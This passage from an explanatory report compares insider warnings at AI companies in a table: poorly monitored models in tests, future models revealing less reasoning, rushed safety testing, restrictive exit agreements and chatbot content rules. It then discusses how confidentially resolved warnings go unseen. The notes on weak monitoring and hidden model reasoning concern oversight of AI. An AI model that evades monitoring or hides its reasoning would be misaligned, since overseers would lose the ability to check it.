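A published policy can still fail in practice. The two employees who complained about monitoring e-mailed executives directly, and such an e-mail might never appear in the quarterly update directors receive about the formal channel. An internal investigation can also fail. After OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in 2023, the company commissioned an inquiry, but the Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

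### The cases compared

In the table, "before the harm" means before the event or product release that the insider was worried about.

| Case | What insiders knew | Whom they told | Did an authority hear before the harm? | Could an official check it? | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI monitoring, 2026 | New models poorly monitored in tests | Executives, months before the attack; later the press | No known report | Yes, from test and monitoring records | It takes concerns seriously and is improving security |
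| OpenAI researchers, 2026 | Future models might reveal less reasoning | Colleagues, an executive and a board member | A senator read press reports; no accident known | Yes, by comparing models | Dismissed them for mishandling information |
| OpenAI exit agreements, 2024 | Contracts punished criticism | The press and the SEC | No, the agreements were already in use | Yes, by reading them | Released most former staff from the terms |
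| GPT-4 in Bing, 2022 | Test before safety approval | The press, in 2024 | No | Yes, from approval records | Microsoft denied it, then reversed its position |
| GPT-4 Omni, 2024 | Rushed safety tests | Managers, then the press | No known report | Partly, from test plans and times | It did not cut corners |
| Microsoft images, 2023–24 | Harmful pictures from simple prompts | Microsoft, OpenAI, Congress, the FTC | No, the product was on sale | Yes, by repeating prompts | Blocked some prompts |
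| Meta chatbot rules, 2025 | Written approval of harmful conversations | The press | No, the rules were in use | Yes, by reading them | Removed the passages |
| OpenAI adult mode, 2026 | Doubts about protecting teenagers | Colleagues; the press reported it later | Possibly, through the press | Partly, by testing age checks | Her dismissal was unrelated |
| Leike, 2024 | Too little computing power for safety work | Company leaders, then the public | No specific harm named | Partly, from computing records | It would raise its safety work to match the stakes |
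| Coxon, 2026 | A general danger from AI | The public | No specific harm named | No specific fault to check | No answer in these accounts |
| Robinson, 2026 | Too little care before launches | The public | No specific harm named | Only with more details | It pauses when it needs to |

Most of the cases come from OpenAI, perhaps because its practices are worse, but perhaps because its employees speak more freely or journalists watch it more closely. Kokotajlo, a persistent critic of OpenAI, told the New York Times that other AI companies were not much better.

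The table also leaves out warnings that led to a fix without becoming public. If an employee reports a fault to a regulator in confidence and the company fixes it, the employee wants to stay anonymous, the company wants to avoid bad publicity, and the regulator has promised not to reveal the source. Warnings that managers ignored can also go unrecorded if no accident followed.

Suppose insiders give 20 warnings. Managers deal with 12, confidential tips lead to solutions for four more, and the remaining four fail and are reported in newspapers. A newspaper reader would see only the four failures, although 16 of the 20 warnings had worked.
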